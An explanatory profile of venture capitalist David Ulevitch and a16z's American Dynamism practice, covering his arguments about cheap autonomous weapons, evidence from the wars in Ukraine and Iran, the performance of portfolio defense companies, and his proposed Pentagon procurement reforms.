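# David Ulevitch on AI, autonomy and Silicon Valley's role in national security

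## Who is David Ulevitch, and what does he argue?

David Ulevitch is an American entrepreneur and a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he helps decide which startups to invest in. He leads its American Dynamism practice, which invests in companies that a16z says serve the US national interest, including makers of drones, satellites and nuclear reactors. In essays and interviews, he argues that cheap autonomous machines are changing war, that technology startups should build them for the US military, and that elected officials should decide how the military uses them.

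He came to the subject through business. According to a16z's *David Ulevitch*, his official biography, he founded the internet security company OpenDNS, which the network equipment maker Cisco bought in 2015 for $635 million. He then ran Cisco's security division. In The Full Ratchet's *504. American Dynamism*, a podcast interview from 2026, he says that he never served in the military and that he first worked with veterans at Cisco. He also had his first government customers there, including the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). He joined a16z in 2018 and made his first defense investment a year later. That was probably in Anduril, a maker of autonomous military systems, because his biography lists it among the investments he led, and a16z's *The Machine Age Fund*, which announces a separate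 hardware fund, dates the firm's first investment in Anduril to 2019.

So Ulevitch met the armed forces as a supplier meets a customer, and he still tends to talk about them in that way.

### What American Dynamism is

Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that the practice covers "anything that makes the American dream more real", by which he means a home in a safe neighborhood, good schools, a short commute and a country able to defend itself. That definition could cover almost any business, but he names defense, energy, public safety and space as the main fields, and he leaves out healthcare only because another a16z team handles it. a16z's *America is Building again* adds education, housing, supply chains and manufacturing. It also gives a more useful test, which is whether a company views the government as a customer, a competitor or a key stakeholder. Ulevitch says most of these companies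 combine hardware and software, usually ordinary hardware with very advanced software.

Katherine Boyle, another general partner, supplied the name and much of the thinking. Boyle, Hays and Coogan (2025), in *Startups & Defense*, introduce her as the architect of the thesis, and a16z podcast notes trace the idea to her essay *Building American Dynamism*. Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm with Marc Andreessen in 2009, gives his account in a16z's *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, a conversation with Andreessen, Boyle and Ulevitch. He says the two founders already wanted to bring American business and American defense back together but had no plan. Ulevitch then told them he wanted to recruit Boyle, who had "this very, very good idea". The show notes to Sourcery's podcast episode *How Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, & David Ulevitch Started a16z's American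 Dynamism* place the start around 2020 and describe Ulevitch and Boyle as former rivals who became co-leads.

It is unclear who runs the practice now. Ulevitch's biography still says he does, but the staff list on a16z's page for the practice omits him and shows Boyle and Connor Love as general partners. The list also omits Erin Price-Wright, whom the Machine Age Fund announcement names with Ulevitch as a lead on many of the firm's hardware investments. The two may have changed roles, or one of the pages may be out of date.

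Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has raised $1.776 billion for its American Dynamism practice across two funds. Horowitz (2024), in *New Funds, New Era*, reported $600 million for the first, and Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, reported $1.176 billion for the second. Ulevitch gives similar figures of about $600 million for the earlier fund and almost $1.2 billion for the latest. Hoffman (2026), in Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, describes the two as a single fund of "a carefully chosen $1.776 billion", a figure that recalls the year of American independence. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) lists the newer one as "American Dynamism Fund 2". That second fund made up a little under 8 percent of the $15 billion that a16z raised in the same round. The $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund, meant for the hardware on which AI runs, is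 separate.

### Silicon Valley and the military

Ulevitch's colleagues present American Dynamism as a return to an older relationship between technology companies and the government. Most of this history comes from Andreessen in the group conversation, and Ulevitch adds little to it. Andreessen says the big technology companies of the 1950s through the 1990s did a great deal of government and defense work and treated it as normal. Netscape, the internet company he and Horowitz built in the 1990s, became a major supplier, and he recalls a first sales call to the Pentagon in 1994. Over the last 15 or 20 years, he says, much of Silicon Valley turned hostile to Washington, and Washington became hostile in return. He attributes this to distrust left over from the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and to a political climate in which people came to see their opponents as immoral. Boyle adds that an engineer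 in Silicon Valley could go a decade without seeing anyone in uniform.

An article from C3 AI (2021) supports the first half of this story but complicates the second. It quotes an official who says of the military's early role in the Valley, "We were the investor, we were the first customer". But C3 AI dates the separation to the late 1970s and the 1980s and attributes it to money. Venture capitalists wanted startups to grow faster than government contracting allowed, while the military planned around aircraft carriers and other big platforms that only the largest contractors could make. C3 AI sells software, so it is not a neutral source either. The difference still matters for Ulevitch's argument, because if slow purchasing drove the two sides apart, friendlier attitudes among engineers will not be enough to bring them back together. He also campaigns for changes in how the Pentagon buys.

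Both accounts are compatible with the episode that Horowitz calls a watershed, Google's work on Project Maven. The Pentagon program used AI to analyze drone footage and could help improve the targeting of drone strikes, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the contract and at least a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told staff that there would be no follow-on contract. Google executives had played down the deal as worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

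Horowitz says that Google "pulled outta the contract", but the company declined to renew it and let it run until March 2019. Maven is also weak evidence that the industry as a whole was unwilling to work with the government. Amazon and Microsoft dominated cloud computing sales to government at the time, as Fortune reported, and Greene's own division was still pursuing a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. Andreessen does acknowledge that the hostility extended to "large components of Silicon Valley, not all".

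Google's later change of position is easier to establish. After the protest, the company published AI principles promising to stay out of weapons and out of surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped those promises on February 4, 2025, as Data Center Dynamics reported. In April 2026, it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Contracts of this kind follow a standard called "all lawful uses", which lets the Pentagon use a supplier's AI for anything the law permits.

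Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal, and the number later rose to about a thousand. Google's managers kept the contract and told staff that the company "proudly" works with the US military. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) spoke to current and former employees who thought staff had lost leverage. Layoffs had made staff easier to ignore, and a former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists people used to organize.

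Andreessen gave a different explanation in the group conversation. He said that the emotion behind earlier staff protests against work for the immigration authorities "had its moment" and was now over. Some of it plainly survives, though. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

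### The argument in four claims

Ulevitch's own case comes down to four claims, which he makes in different places and with different degrees of care.

**Autonomy is changing war.** In *How the U.S. Can Rewire the Pentagon for a New Era*, an essay published by a16z, Smith and Ulevitch (2023) write that low-cost weapons and "attritable tech" are "upending how militaries fight". An attritable system is a drone, missile or vessel cheap enough that commanders can afford to lose it. Ulevitch often discusses cheapness and autonomy together, but they are separate properties. Many cheap drones are piloted by a human over radio, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or detecting an enemy's radio, radar and navigation signals) makes autonomy useful for cheap drones, because a drone that loses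 its pilot's signal has to guide itself or fail. Smith and Ulevitch expect the winner of the next big war to resemble "a distributed computer operating at scale", with drones among the devices that collect data and act on it.

**Startups can supply this technology better than the established contractors.** The established contractors, called prime contractors, are large companies such as Lockheed Martin that hold major weapons contracts directly with the Pentagon. "They don't have the best talent, they don't have the startup mentality," Ulevitch said of the incumbents in the group conversation. He also said they suffer from the innovator's dilemma, the reluctance of successful companies to build products that would undercut the ones they already sell. He blamed mergers among defense companies for cost overruns, delays and weak price competition.

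A startup's goal is to win a program of record, a military purchase with its own continuing line in the Pentagon's budget. Congress shapes how companies compete for these programs through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, including rules for buying weapons. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that even after winning a contract, a missile company has to build the factory and deliver the missiles before it can count the revenue. He said a16z had not seen that delay before in venture-backed companies.

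**People who serve deserve the best tools.** Ulevitch starts from the commercial principle that customers should get the best technology available, and extends it to government, police and first responders. "To hold those back from people just seems wrong," he said in the group conversation. He argued that even people who do not want to support the police could accept that officers should have the technology that makes them most objective and effective. In the same discussion, Horowitz made a sharper version of the argument about the military, asking what kind of moral position would deny good equipment to friends who risk their lives.

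**Ulevitch argues that the elected government, not the supplier, should decide how a product is used.** He said this most directly in March 2026, when Hoffman asked him about the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that would not agree to allow every lawful use of its technology. "We elect leaders, leaders make laws, there's lots of oversight," he said, describing the view of people who supply the government willingly. He added that he trusts that system. He would not want to be the person officials call for permission to carry out a command, and he said he does not have "a God complex". He reasons the same way about local policing. Some communities will accept license-plate cameras in exchange for less crime, and he thinks the choice belongs to them. He sits on the board of Flock Safety, which sells such cameras.

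The claims about autonomy and startups are partly predictions, which events may or may not bear out. A reader could accept that cheap drones will decide battles and still doubt that venture-backed companies are best placed to build them. The other two claims are moral and political. The claim about tools depends heavily on the one about elected government, because handing over the best technology without conditions is much easier to defend if laws and oversight actually control how it is used.

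### Where he has said it

Ulevitch has published these views in essays and short posts on the a16z site, but not at book length. Many of the essays have several authors. He wrote *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* with Boyle and Matt Cronin, and an essay on the electricity grid with Price-Wright and Ryan McEntush, but a16z lists *Investing Capital to Defend the Nation* under his name alone. He was willing to sign the joint essays, but any given idea in them may have come from a co-author.

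In the interviews Ulevitch speaks for himself, but often to people sympathetic to him. Nick Moran, the host of The Full Ratchet, is also a venture investor. When Ulevitch told him that four of the five reforms he had proposed were now in the NDAA, Moran congratulated him and did not ask which one was missing or how closely the law followed the proposals. Sourcery's episode carried advertising from three companies, and its notes end with "American Dynamism is awesome". The group conversation is among colleagues on their own firm's channel. a16z posted it on November 19, 2025, which fits Andreessen's remark that the 1994 sales call was 31 years ago.

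Journalists' interviews with Ulevitch have been shorter. Axios' *David Ulevitch* (2025) is a brief question-and-answer piece in which he calls the world "incredibly spicy". Hoffman pressed harder, suggesting that venture capitalists might have talked themselves into hardware because they liked its politics. Ulevitch answered in terms of returns, saying that automated factories can now make hardware a high-margin business. Quotations from The Full Ratchet need some care because it used AI for its transcript, which renders Anduril, the best-known defense company in his portfolio, as both "Andrew" and "Android".

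## Why does he expect AI and autonomy to decide future wars?

Ulevitch expects armies that can build, lose and improve large numbers of cheap machines to beat armies that depend on a few expensive ones. AI matters to this argument mainly because it lets a cheap machine keep working when an enemy jams its signals.

### How the mechanism works

Ulevitch's reasoning starts with price. In *Principals*, a 2026 interview in Arena Magazine, he says that manufacturers can now produce low-cost drones and missiles as commodities, and that builders have shifted from larger systems to smaller, more expendable ones. If a drone is cheap to replace, a commander can send it where a crewed aircraft would be too great a risk.

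Jamming can cut a cheap drone off from both its pilot and GPS. With computer vision, the drone can still estimate its position from the ground passing below, recognize a target by its shape and steer toward it. Ulevitch points out that whole regions have lost GPS in recent wars, and he thinks small systems can now attack without any radio contact.

The enemy will then look for a countermeasure, so the speed of updates also matters. Ulevitch admires how Ukrainian developers field a new drone capability the next day, collect feedback and fly another version a week later.

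The last step in the argument is quantity. Smith and Ulevitch complain that the B-21 bomber costs an estimated $700 million per aircraft, by their estimate 140 times the price of a Second World War B-24 after inflation. The comparison is a little unfair, since one stealth bomber with guided bombs can do work that once took many B-24s. But their argument depends on the fact that the Pentagon cannot replace a lost B-21 quickly.

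### An army modeled on a distributed computer

In a 2023 essay, Smith, a former military helicopter pilot, and Ulevitch used a distributed computer as a model for the armed forces. A distributed computer is a set of ordinary machines that share work over a network, so if one fails, the others keep running. The essay contains five ideas about how to design the force, as well as proposals on testing, certification and buyers' incentives.

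They begin with commodity hardware. Cloud computing companies treat servers as "cattle" instead of "pets", replacing broken machines rather than repairing them. The military equivalent would be to buy many drones and sensors as interchangeable units and make them in small factories, some close to the fighting.

The Pentagon would also own the interfaces, the specifications for how parts of a weapon connect. A startup could then offer a better sensor for an existing aircraft without the original manufacturer's cooperation. Their precedent is Have Blue, the prototype for the F-117 stealth aircraft. Lockheed's engineers combined engines from the F-5, a flight computer from the F-16 and a navigation system from the B-52, and built two aircraft for $30 million.

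Data would need translation, because an F-16's radar images and an Apache helicopter's infrared video come in different formats. Smith and Ulevitch prefer software that finds a chain of existing converters, much as an English speaker might talk to an Arabic speaker through someone who knows French, over forcing one format on everybody. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a program called STITCHES that does this.

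The essay's best example is for its fourth idea, remote software updates. When Russian forces jammed Ukraine's terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, the company's engineers identified the type of jamming and sent a fix from another continent.

Finally, the network should have no single point of failure. The Russian cruiser Moskva (the essay calls it a destroyer) provided radar cover for the entire Black Sea fleet, which lost that cover when Ukraine sank the ship. Starlink, by contrast, had more than 3,500 satellites when Smith and Ulevitch wrote, so a terminal that lost contact with one could use another.

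Later events complicate the Starlink example. By January 2026, Russian developers had begun fitting Starlink terminals to drones at scale, which extended the drones' range, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Ukraine restricted that use a month later, according to Zagorodnyuk's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026). Starlink is hard to jam, but it belongs to one company, and an army can lose access while every satellite still works. Smith and Ulevitch overlooked this ownership risk when they looked for critical points in the hardware.

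Their general idea about networks has held up better. Jack Watling studied Ukrainian units for *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper from the London defense institute RUSI. He concluded that the most transformative change was constant observation of the battlefield, with video and sensor feeds combined across the force. A senior Ukrainian official expects AI systems to join into unified networks that speed up decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). This is close to the essay's prediction, but it is still a forecast.

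### A Patriot missile against a Shahed drone

People usually show why cheap drones matter by comparing the price of an attacking drone with that of the missile that shoots it down. MiGFlug's *The Interceptor You Cannot Afford* puts the newest Patriot interceptor at about $4.2 million, based on the US Army's budget request for 2025. For the Shahed, Iran's one-way attack drone, it cites estimates of $20,000 to $50,000 from RUSI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At those prices, the interceptor costs 84 to 210 times as much as the drone. Arthur Erickson, who runs a drone manufacturer, gave The News a lower range for interceptions in general, from 10 to 1 up to 60 or 70 to 1.

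The ratio compares two weapons and leaves out what the missile protects. If a Patriot has a 90 percent chance of stopping a drone that would otherwise hit, firing it is worth the money whenever the expected damage exceeds $4.2 million divided by 0.9, or about $4.7 million. A power plant or an airbase is worth far more than that, even without counting lives. Bloomberg's *Iran's Missile Math* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates reported interception rates above 90 percent against Iranian drones and ballistic missiles, so the assumption is realistic if those reports are accurate.

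Low hit rates raise the attacker's costs too. RUSI researchers found that only about 10 percent of Ukrainian drones reach well-defended targets in Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. If Shaheds got through at the same rate, Iran would spend $200,000 to $500,000 for each one that reached its target.

Cheaper defenses could reverse the cost ratio. Merops interceptor drones cost under $20,000 each and have reportedly destroyed a large share of the Shaheds that Russia launched, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Ukrainian manufacturer Wild Hornets said in a story carried by WHMI that it can make an interceptor for as little as $1,400 and that its drones are 90 percent effective. At that price, the defender would spend less than a tenth as much as the attacker, although Wild Hornets' figures are a seller's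 claims about its own product.

Such weapons do not simply replace the Patriot, which TRT World says can hit a drone 27 miles away. Merops works at short range, so a defender needs units near everything worth protecting. The United States sent thousands of Merops units to the Middle East after the Iran war began, but Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* could not establish whether troops had deployed them.

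For now, the number of interceptors may be a bigger problem than their price, because a country can overspend on interceptions for a while but can't fire missiles that haven't been built yet. Fox News reported estimates from JINSA, another Washington think tank, that Bahrain may have fired up to 87 percent of its Patriot missiles during the war, and the Emirates and Kuwait roughly 75 percent.

### What he has said about full autonomy

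Two of Ulevitch's statements about autonomous weapons seem to conflict. When Axios asked him in February 2025 when robots alone would wage wars, he said that was still some way off. He cited regulation and policy among the reasons "why we're not going to have a fully autonomous robot warrior". In the Arena interview a year later, he said armies can already send out small systems to find a target and try to attack it "without any human intervention".

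The two remarks are mostly compatible. At Axios he was talking about permission to use autonomous machines and about wars without human fighters, while at Arena he was describing what a single small machine can do. A government could own such machines and still forbid its forces to use them freely, or allow them only against incoming drones. He also told Axios that autonomy and computer vision would play "incredibly strong roles" in the next major US conflict, so he had not changed his mind that warfare is moving toward autonomy.

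There is still disagreement about how much the rules will restrain autonomous weapons. The small systems he described at Arena are already autonomous weapons, though they look nothing like robot soldiers. If armies launch thousands of them, the absence of a "robot warrior" will do little to reassure anyone worried about machines choosing targets. In *Welcome General (R) Bryan P. Fenton* (Ulevitch, 2026), a post announcing a new adviser, he writes that better technology should not replace the human mission and that software can cut critical decisions from hours to seconds. A person with seconds to decide may be able to do little more than approve what the software recommends. Neither interviewer asked him which rules he had in mind or what limits he would set.

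### Parts that may stop arriving

His plan for large numbers of cheap machines depends on a large supply of cheap parts, many of them from China. He told Axios that "it's hard to fight the robot war people envision" if China refuses to ship batteries, motors or actuators (the devices that move a machine's parts). He called the supply chain probably the biggest problem the defense industry doesn't discuss enough.

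Allies may not be able to help either. Ulevitch asked listeners of The Full Ratchet to imagine that the United States suddenly needed 10,000 missiles that relied on South Korean gyroscopes to stay on course. He expects that South Korea would keep the gyroscopes for itself in a major war in the region. He wants batteries, motors and the simpler chips that guide missiles to be made in the United States or in countries it could still reach during a war, such as Canada and Mexico. He does not want every part made in America, and he accepts that Taiwan will keep producing the most advanced chips.

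In a16z's group conversation, Ulevitch said that China had already put three of the firm's companies on its "unreliable entities list" and that they could no longer buy Chinese batteries. He did not name them or say how much production they had lost. Boyle added that Chinese suppliers have sold to both sides in Ukraine and expanded their factories as a result, while American ones have not.

The supply argument is persuasive, but it makes the 2023 essay's proposal harder to carry out. Smith and Ulevitch wanted hardware so standard that the Pentagon could swap one supplier for another. Drone parts are standard and cheap today partly because Chinese factories make so many of them, and American replacements may cost more, at least at first. Ulevitch hopes automated factories will close that cost gap. a16z has invested in a US manufacturer of motors and actuators, so it stands to gain if the Pentagon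 agrees with him.

Research on US munitions stocks supports his broader worry about resupply. He told Arena that the United States had used up a massive amount of ordnance against Iran and would need years to replace it. According to Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), CSIS analysts found that the 39-day air campaign left enough munitions for current operations but significantly weakened preparation for future wars.

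### The evidence from Ukraine

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. At the start of the full-scale war, artillery caused about 80 percent, according to Euromaidan Press. By 2025, Ukrainian estimates attributed more than 70 percent of losses on both sides to drones (Meduza, 2025). AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports a Latvian intelligence estimate of 70 to 80 percent of those killed and injured. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, gave a figure of 95 percent in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), but he was counting strikes, many of which may injure nobody. Most of these numbers come from Ukraine or its supporters and none is precise, but the change since 2022 is too large for that to matter much.

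AI's contribution is much less clear. Ukraine made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, according to Zagorodnyuk, and the vast majority were small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. The casualty figures are therefore good evidence that large numbers of cheap, precise weapons are effective, but weaker evidence that autonomy is.

Jamming stops many of these drones, as Ulevitch says. Watling found that electronic warfare can deny an area to radio-controlled FPVs, and that bad weather also grounds them. But both armies also counter jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fiber-optic cable. Software that locks onto a target for the final approach had disappointed the Ukrainian operators Watling interviewed in 2025. One commander said it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" except against targets such as antennas and air defense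 systems, whose outlines are regular enough for the software to follow.

The technology has advanced since then but is not yet fully autonomous. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and reports that humans still oversee decisions to attack. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that both sides now use AI to navigate, recognize targets and guide drones to them. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

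Scholars also disagree about how far drones replace older weapons. According to the Hoover Institution, drones have taken over every function of crewed aviation except transport and have ended the massed use of tanks. Dr. Molloy, quoted by UNSW (2026), sees "evolution, not revolution" and considers armored forces essential for breaking through enemy lines and holding ground. Watling's fieldwork is closer to Molloy's view. The most successful Ukrainian assault units he observed used drones to find and isolate the enemy, artillery to destroy dug-in positions, and armored vehicles to carry infantry forward. Properly modified tanks could survive 10 to 15 hits from FPV drones with repairable damage. Senior drone officers told him that Ukraine uses FPVs inefficiently because it lacks alternatives.

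Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, accepts that other weapons remain necessary but calls the point irrelevant. He argues that a revolution in warfare changes the balance between weapons and how armies organize around them, and that drones have changed both. His argument is compatible with Smith and Ulevitch's view, since they wrote that expensive platforms are still useful. But such a revolution doesn't mean drones will decide who wins, and the Latvian analysts concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely.

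### The evidence from Iran

Ulevitch told Axios that large carrier groups would not be representative of how the United States fights in future. The wars with Iran are a better test of that claim, and traditional forces did a great deal of the attacking in both. In June 2025, Israel destroyed Iranian radars in its opening strikes and then held air superiority for 12 days, according to FPRI (2025). CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* describes US destroyers and submarines striking targets on land in the 2026 war.

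Iran was still able to hit back, launching more than 2,000 one-way drones in the first days of the 2026 war. Some reached their targets despite defenses worth billions of dollars. Fortune (2026) reported hits on cities and power plants in neighboring countries, and an attack on a US base in Baghdad in early April. Zagorodnyuk takes this as proof that controlling the air at high altitude no longer brings control at low altitude.

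That strongly supports Ulevitch's view of cheap weapons and his warning about stocks. It barely supports his view of AI, because the Shahed is a simple machine with a motorcycle-type engine, and Iran did its damage by launching them in large numbers.

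## Which defense companies does he back, and how would he change military buying?

Ulevitch backs companies that make drones, drone boats and the software that controls them. He wants the Pentagon to buy these products faster and with fewer conditions. Independent reports are mixed on how well the products work, and Congress has adopted only part of what he proposed.

### What the companies make

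His closest link is to Anduril, in which a16z first invested in 2019. Anduril's main product is Lattice, software that combines data from many sensors and directs drones and weapons. The company also makes the Altius attack drone, the Ghost reconnaissance drone, the Anvil interceptor and the Fury uncrewed jet fighter.

Saronic builds drone boats, including the Corsair. Skydio makes small drones that use cameras to steer around obstacles, and CX2 makes electronic warfare equipment. The Full Ratchet introduced Saronic and CX2 as investments of the American Dynamism practice, and Ulevitch discussed Skydio as an a16z company in Sourcery's *$635M Exit → $600M Fund*. Neither interview shows that he led those deals. Shield AI, which makes the V-BAT surveillance drone, is an a16z investment but not one of his.

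### Why he prefers startups

The Pentagon traditionally writes detailed requirements for a weapon and then pays a prime contractor to develop it. Anduril instead develops a product with its investors' money and then offers it to the Pentagon. Sourcery describes this as a16z's general model, in which private investors pay for research and the government buys the result.

Under this arrangement, investors rather than taxpayers lose the money if a prototype fails, and companies have a strong reason to finish quickly because they earn nothing until they sell. Ulevitch told Arena Magazine that Anduril also gets to help shape requirements because it builds before they are final. That helps Anduril but could hurt competition, because a company that helps write a requirement can steer it toward its own product.

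Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that when the government commits to spending $400 million with a company, the company can borrow $200 million from other lenders to build its factory. Because the lenders are relying on the government's commitment, some of the risk moves back to the public. He also said that one product may be ready to deliver immediately while another takes 18 months. He prefers companies that make as many of their own parts as possible, citing Anduril, which bought its own machine tools.

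### How the products have performed

Anduril has the best-documented failures. The headline of The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) quotes the company's reply. More than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, and sailors warned of a possible loss of life, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* explains that the boats, which were running Lattice, shut down because they had not followed their instructions. That summer, a mechanical fault damaged Fury's engine on the ground, and a test of Anvil started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

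Altius then crashed twice in Air Force tests in November. In one test it fell from 2.4 kilometers, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Anduril chief executive Brian Schimpf told Semafor that people in an industry look for ways to knock down a company that disrupts it.

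Anduril's defense of its tests is reasonable, because engineers who push prototypes hard will break some of them. The OECD's *Anduril's YFQ-44A Autonomous Combat Drone Completes First Flight Test* (2025) reports that Fury made its first flight in October 2025, only months after the engine damage, in a semi-autonomous mode. The Army also chose Lattice to control its defenses against drones after the software detected, tracked and stopped targets at a desert test range, according to the OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025).

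The complaints from Ukraine are more serious, because soldiers there were using the drones in combat. Front-line troops of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. Ukrainian personnel also found that Ghost performed poorly when Russia jammed satellite navigation, the problem that Ulevitch expects autonomy to solve. But Britain announced a £30 million contract in March 2025 to send more Altius drones to Ukraine's navy, and the British government says the navy is satisfied with them, according to DroneXL (2025). Anduril may have improved the drone, or it may work better over the Black Sea than at the front.

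Saronic has a shorter record. In August 2025, Reuters described a Navy test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. Saronic built one of the boats and its rival BlackSea built the other. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside control software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the collision.

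Ukraine's sea drones cost close to $250,000 each and are mostly remote-controlled, according to the same report. The United States wants boats that can move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. If autonomous boats cost that much, a commander can't afford to lose many of them, and Ulevitch's argument for cheap autonomous weapons is harder to apply to boats. At the time of the report, Saronic had earned at least $20 million from prototype agreements with the government and had not announced a major contract. Its investors, including a16z, had valued it at $4 billion, 200 times that amount.

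Shield AI has the best results in Ukraine of the companies discussed here. Its engineers spent eight months of 2024 changing the V-BAT until it passed Ukraine's jamming tests, according to Fortune (2025), and in 2025 the drone flew more than 35 missions and identified over 200 Russian targets. This supports what Ulevitch says about quick revision after feedback from the field. But the V-BAT's contribution is still small, since Ukraine used millions of drones that year. Ukrainian manufacturers supplied 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024, according to Fedorov, quoted by Reuters. So most of the evidence that cheap drones work comes from Ukrainian companies, not from those in a16z's portfolio.

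### What he thinks is wrong with military buying

Ulevitch first complains that the Pentagon's requirements are too specific. He told Arena Magazine that it should ask for a missile that flies 1,000 kilometers, carries a certain payload and fits a certain launch tube. Instead, officials may dictate the type of propellant or ask for a Tomahawk by name, which shuts out other missiles that would do the same job.

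New companies also struggle to prove themselves because officials have traditionally counted only earlier government defense contracts when judging bidders' past performance. A startup that has never held one therefore lacks the record it needs to win its first.

Smith and Ulevitch also complained in their 2023 essay that the Pentagon tests and certifies every change to a weapon on schedules that suit hardware, while software developers release updates continuously. They proposed automating more of the tests and using a shorter process when a developer only switches on a feature already present in certified software.

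Smith and Ulevitch also criticized the incentives for officials who choose suppliers. Nobody gets fired for picking a prime contractor whose project runs late and over budget, but an official who picks an untested startup takes the blame if it fails and gets little reward if it succeeds. They wanted the Pentagon to reward officials for taking sensible risks, but did not explain how it would tell a sensible risk that failed from a bad decision, which is the hard part of any such scheme.

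### A ten-year contract with one year of money

Ulevitch told Arena that a company might hold a ten-year contract to supply missiles, but Congress provides the money one year at a time. He asked why the company would ever buy more than one year of parts.

He is right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a year's parts cost $100 million, and a supplier offers 10 percent off next year's parts if the company buys them now. If Congress funds the second year, the company saves $10 million. If Congress doesn't, the company has spent $90 million on parts it may be unable to use. A 10 percent chance of losing $90 million cancels out a 90 percent chance of saving $10 million, so buying early makes sense only if the risk of losing the funding is below 10 percent. Interest on the $90 million lowers that limit.

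The risk also grows with time. If Congress has a 5 percent chance of ending the program each year, the program has only a 63 percent chance of reaching its tenth year. The company therefore orders one year of parts, its suppliers see one year of demand, and neither the company nor its suppliers expand their factories. When the Pentagon suddenly needs more missiles, the company has to order parts and rehire workers before it can make them.

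Ulevitch wants Congress to make multi-year commitments, although this was not one of his five published reforms. Congress has moved in that direction with Section 804 of the NDAA for 2026, which permits multi-year purchases of certain munitions, including the Tomahawk, the newest Patriot interceptor and some low-cost weapons, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). If the government cancels such a contract, it normally owes the supplier a payment, which would cover some or all of the $90 million loss in the example. The law does not guarantee that the Pentagon will sign these contracts, and prime contractors make the best-known missiles on the list, so they may benefit before any startup does.

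Annual funding, though, lets Congress stop paying for a weapon that doesn't work or that the military no longer needs. If weapons change as fast as the Ukrainian drones Ulevitch admires, a ten-year stock of parts could be obsolete long before anyone uses it. His proposal makes most sense for parts that many designs share, such as rocket motors.

### The five reforms and the law

In *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* (2025), Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin proposed five changes to military buying and compared the present system to Soviet central planning. Three months later, President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026. By Ulevitch's count, it included four of the five changes. He couldn't remember which was missing, but said "commercial first" was certainly included.

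| Proposed reform | What Congress enacted | Did Congress adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial first: buy commercial products where possible | Officials must research the market, with senior staff involved, before deciding that no commercial product is available | Partly |
| Portfolio acquisition: manage related programs together | A new senior official oversees a group of programs and can make trade-offs among them | Largely |
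| Past performance: reward merit over incumbency | The Pentagon must issue guidance by December 18, 2026, on when to count commercial work | Partly |
| A wider definition of "nontraditional" contractor | The definition stays the same, but companies that meet it get more exemptions | No |
| Workforce reform: change officials' incentives | The Pentagon must set performance objectives for civilian staff and review the university that trains them | Partly |

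His count is correct in that Congress passed something on four of the five subjects, but it is generous if it means that Congress passed what he asked for. a16z's *Defense Acquisition Reform* lists the wider definition as missing and commercial first as unfinished. Congress dropped a Senate provision that would have required the Pentagon to buy commercial items through commercial procedures unless it needed a system made specially for defense. a16z is therefore still asking for more legislation on commercial first, the reform Ulevitch was sure about. Field (2025) views the enacted text more favorably in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* and thinks commercial products are now effectively the starting point.

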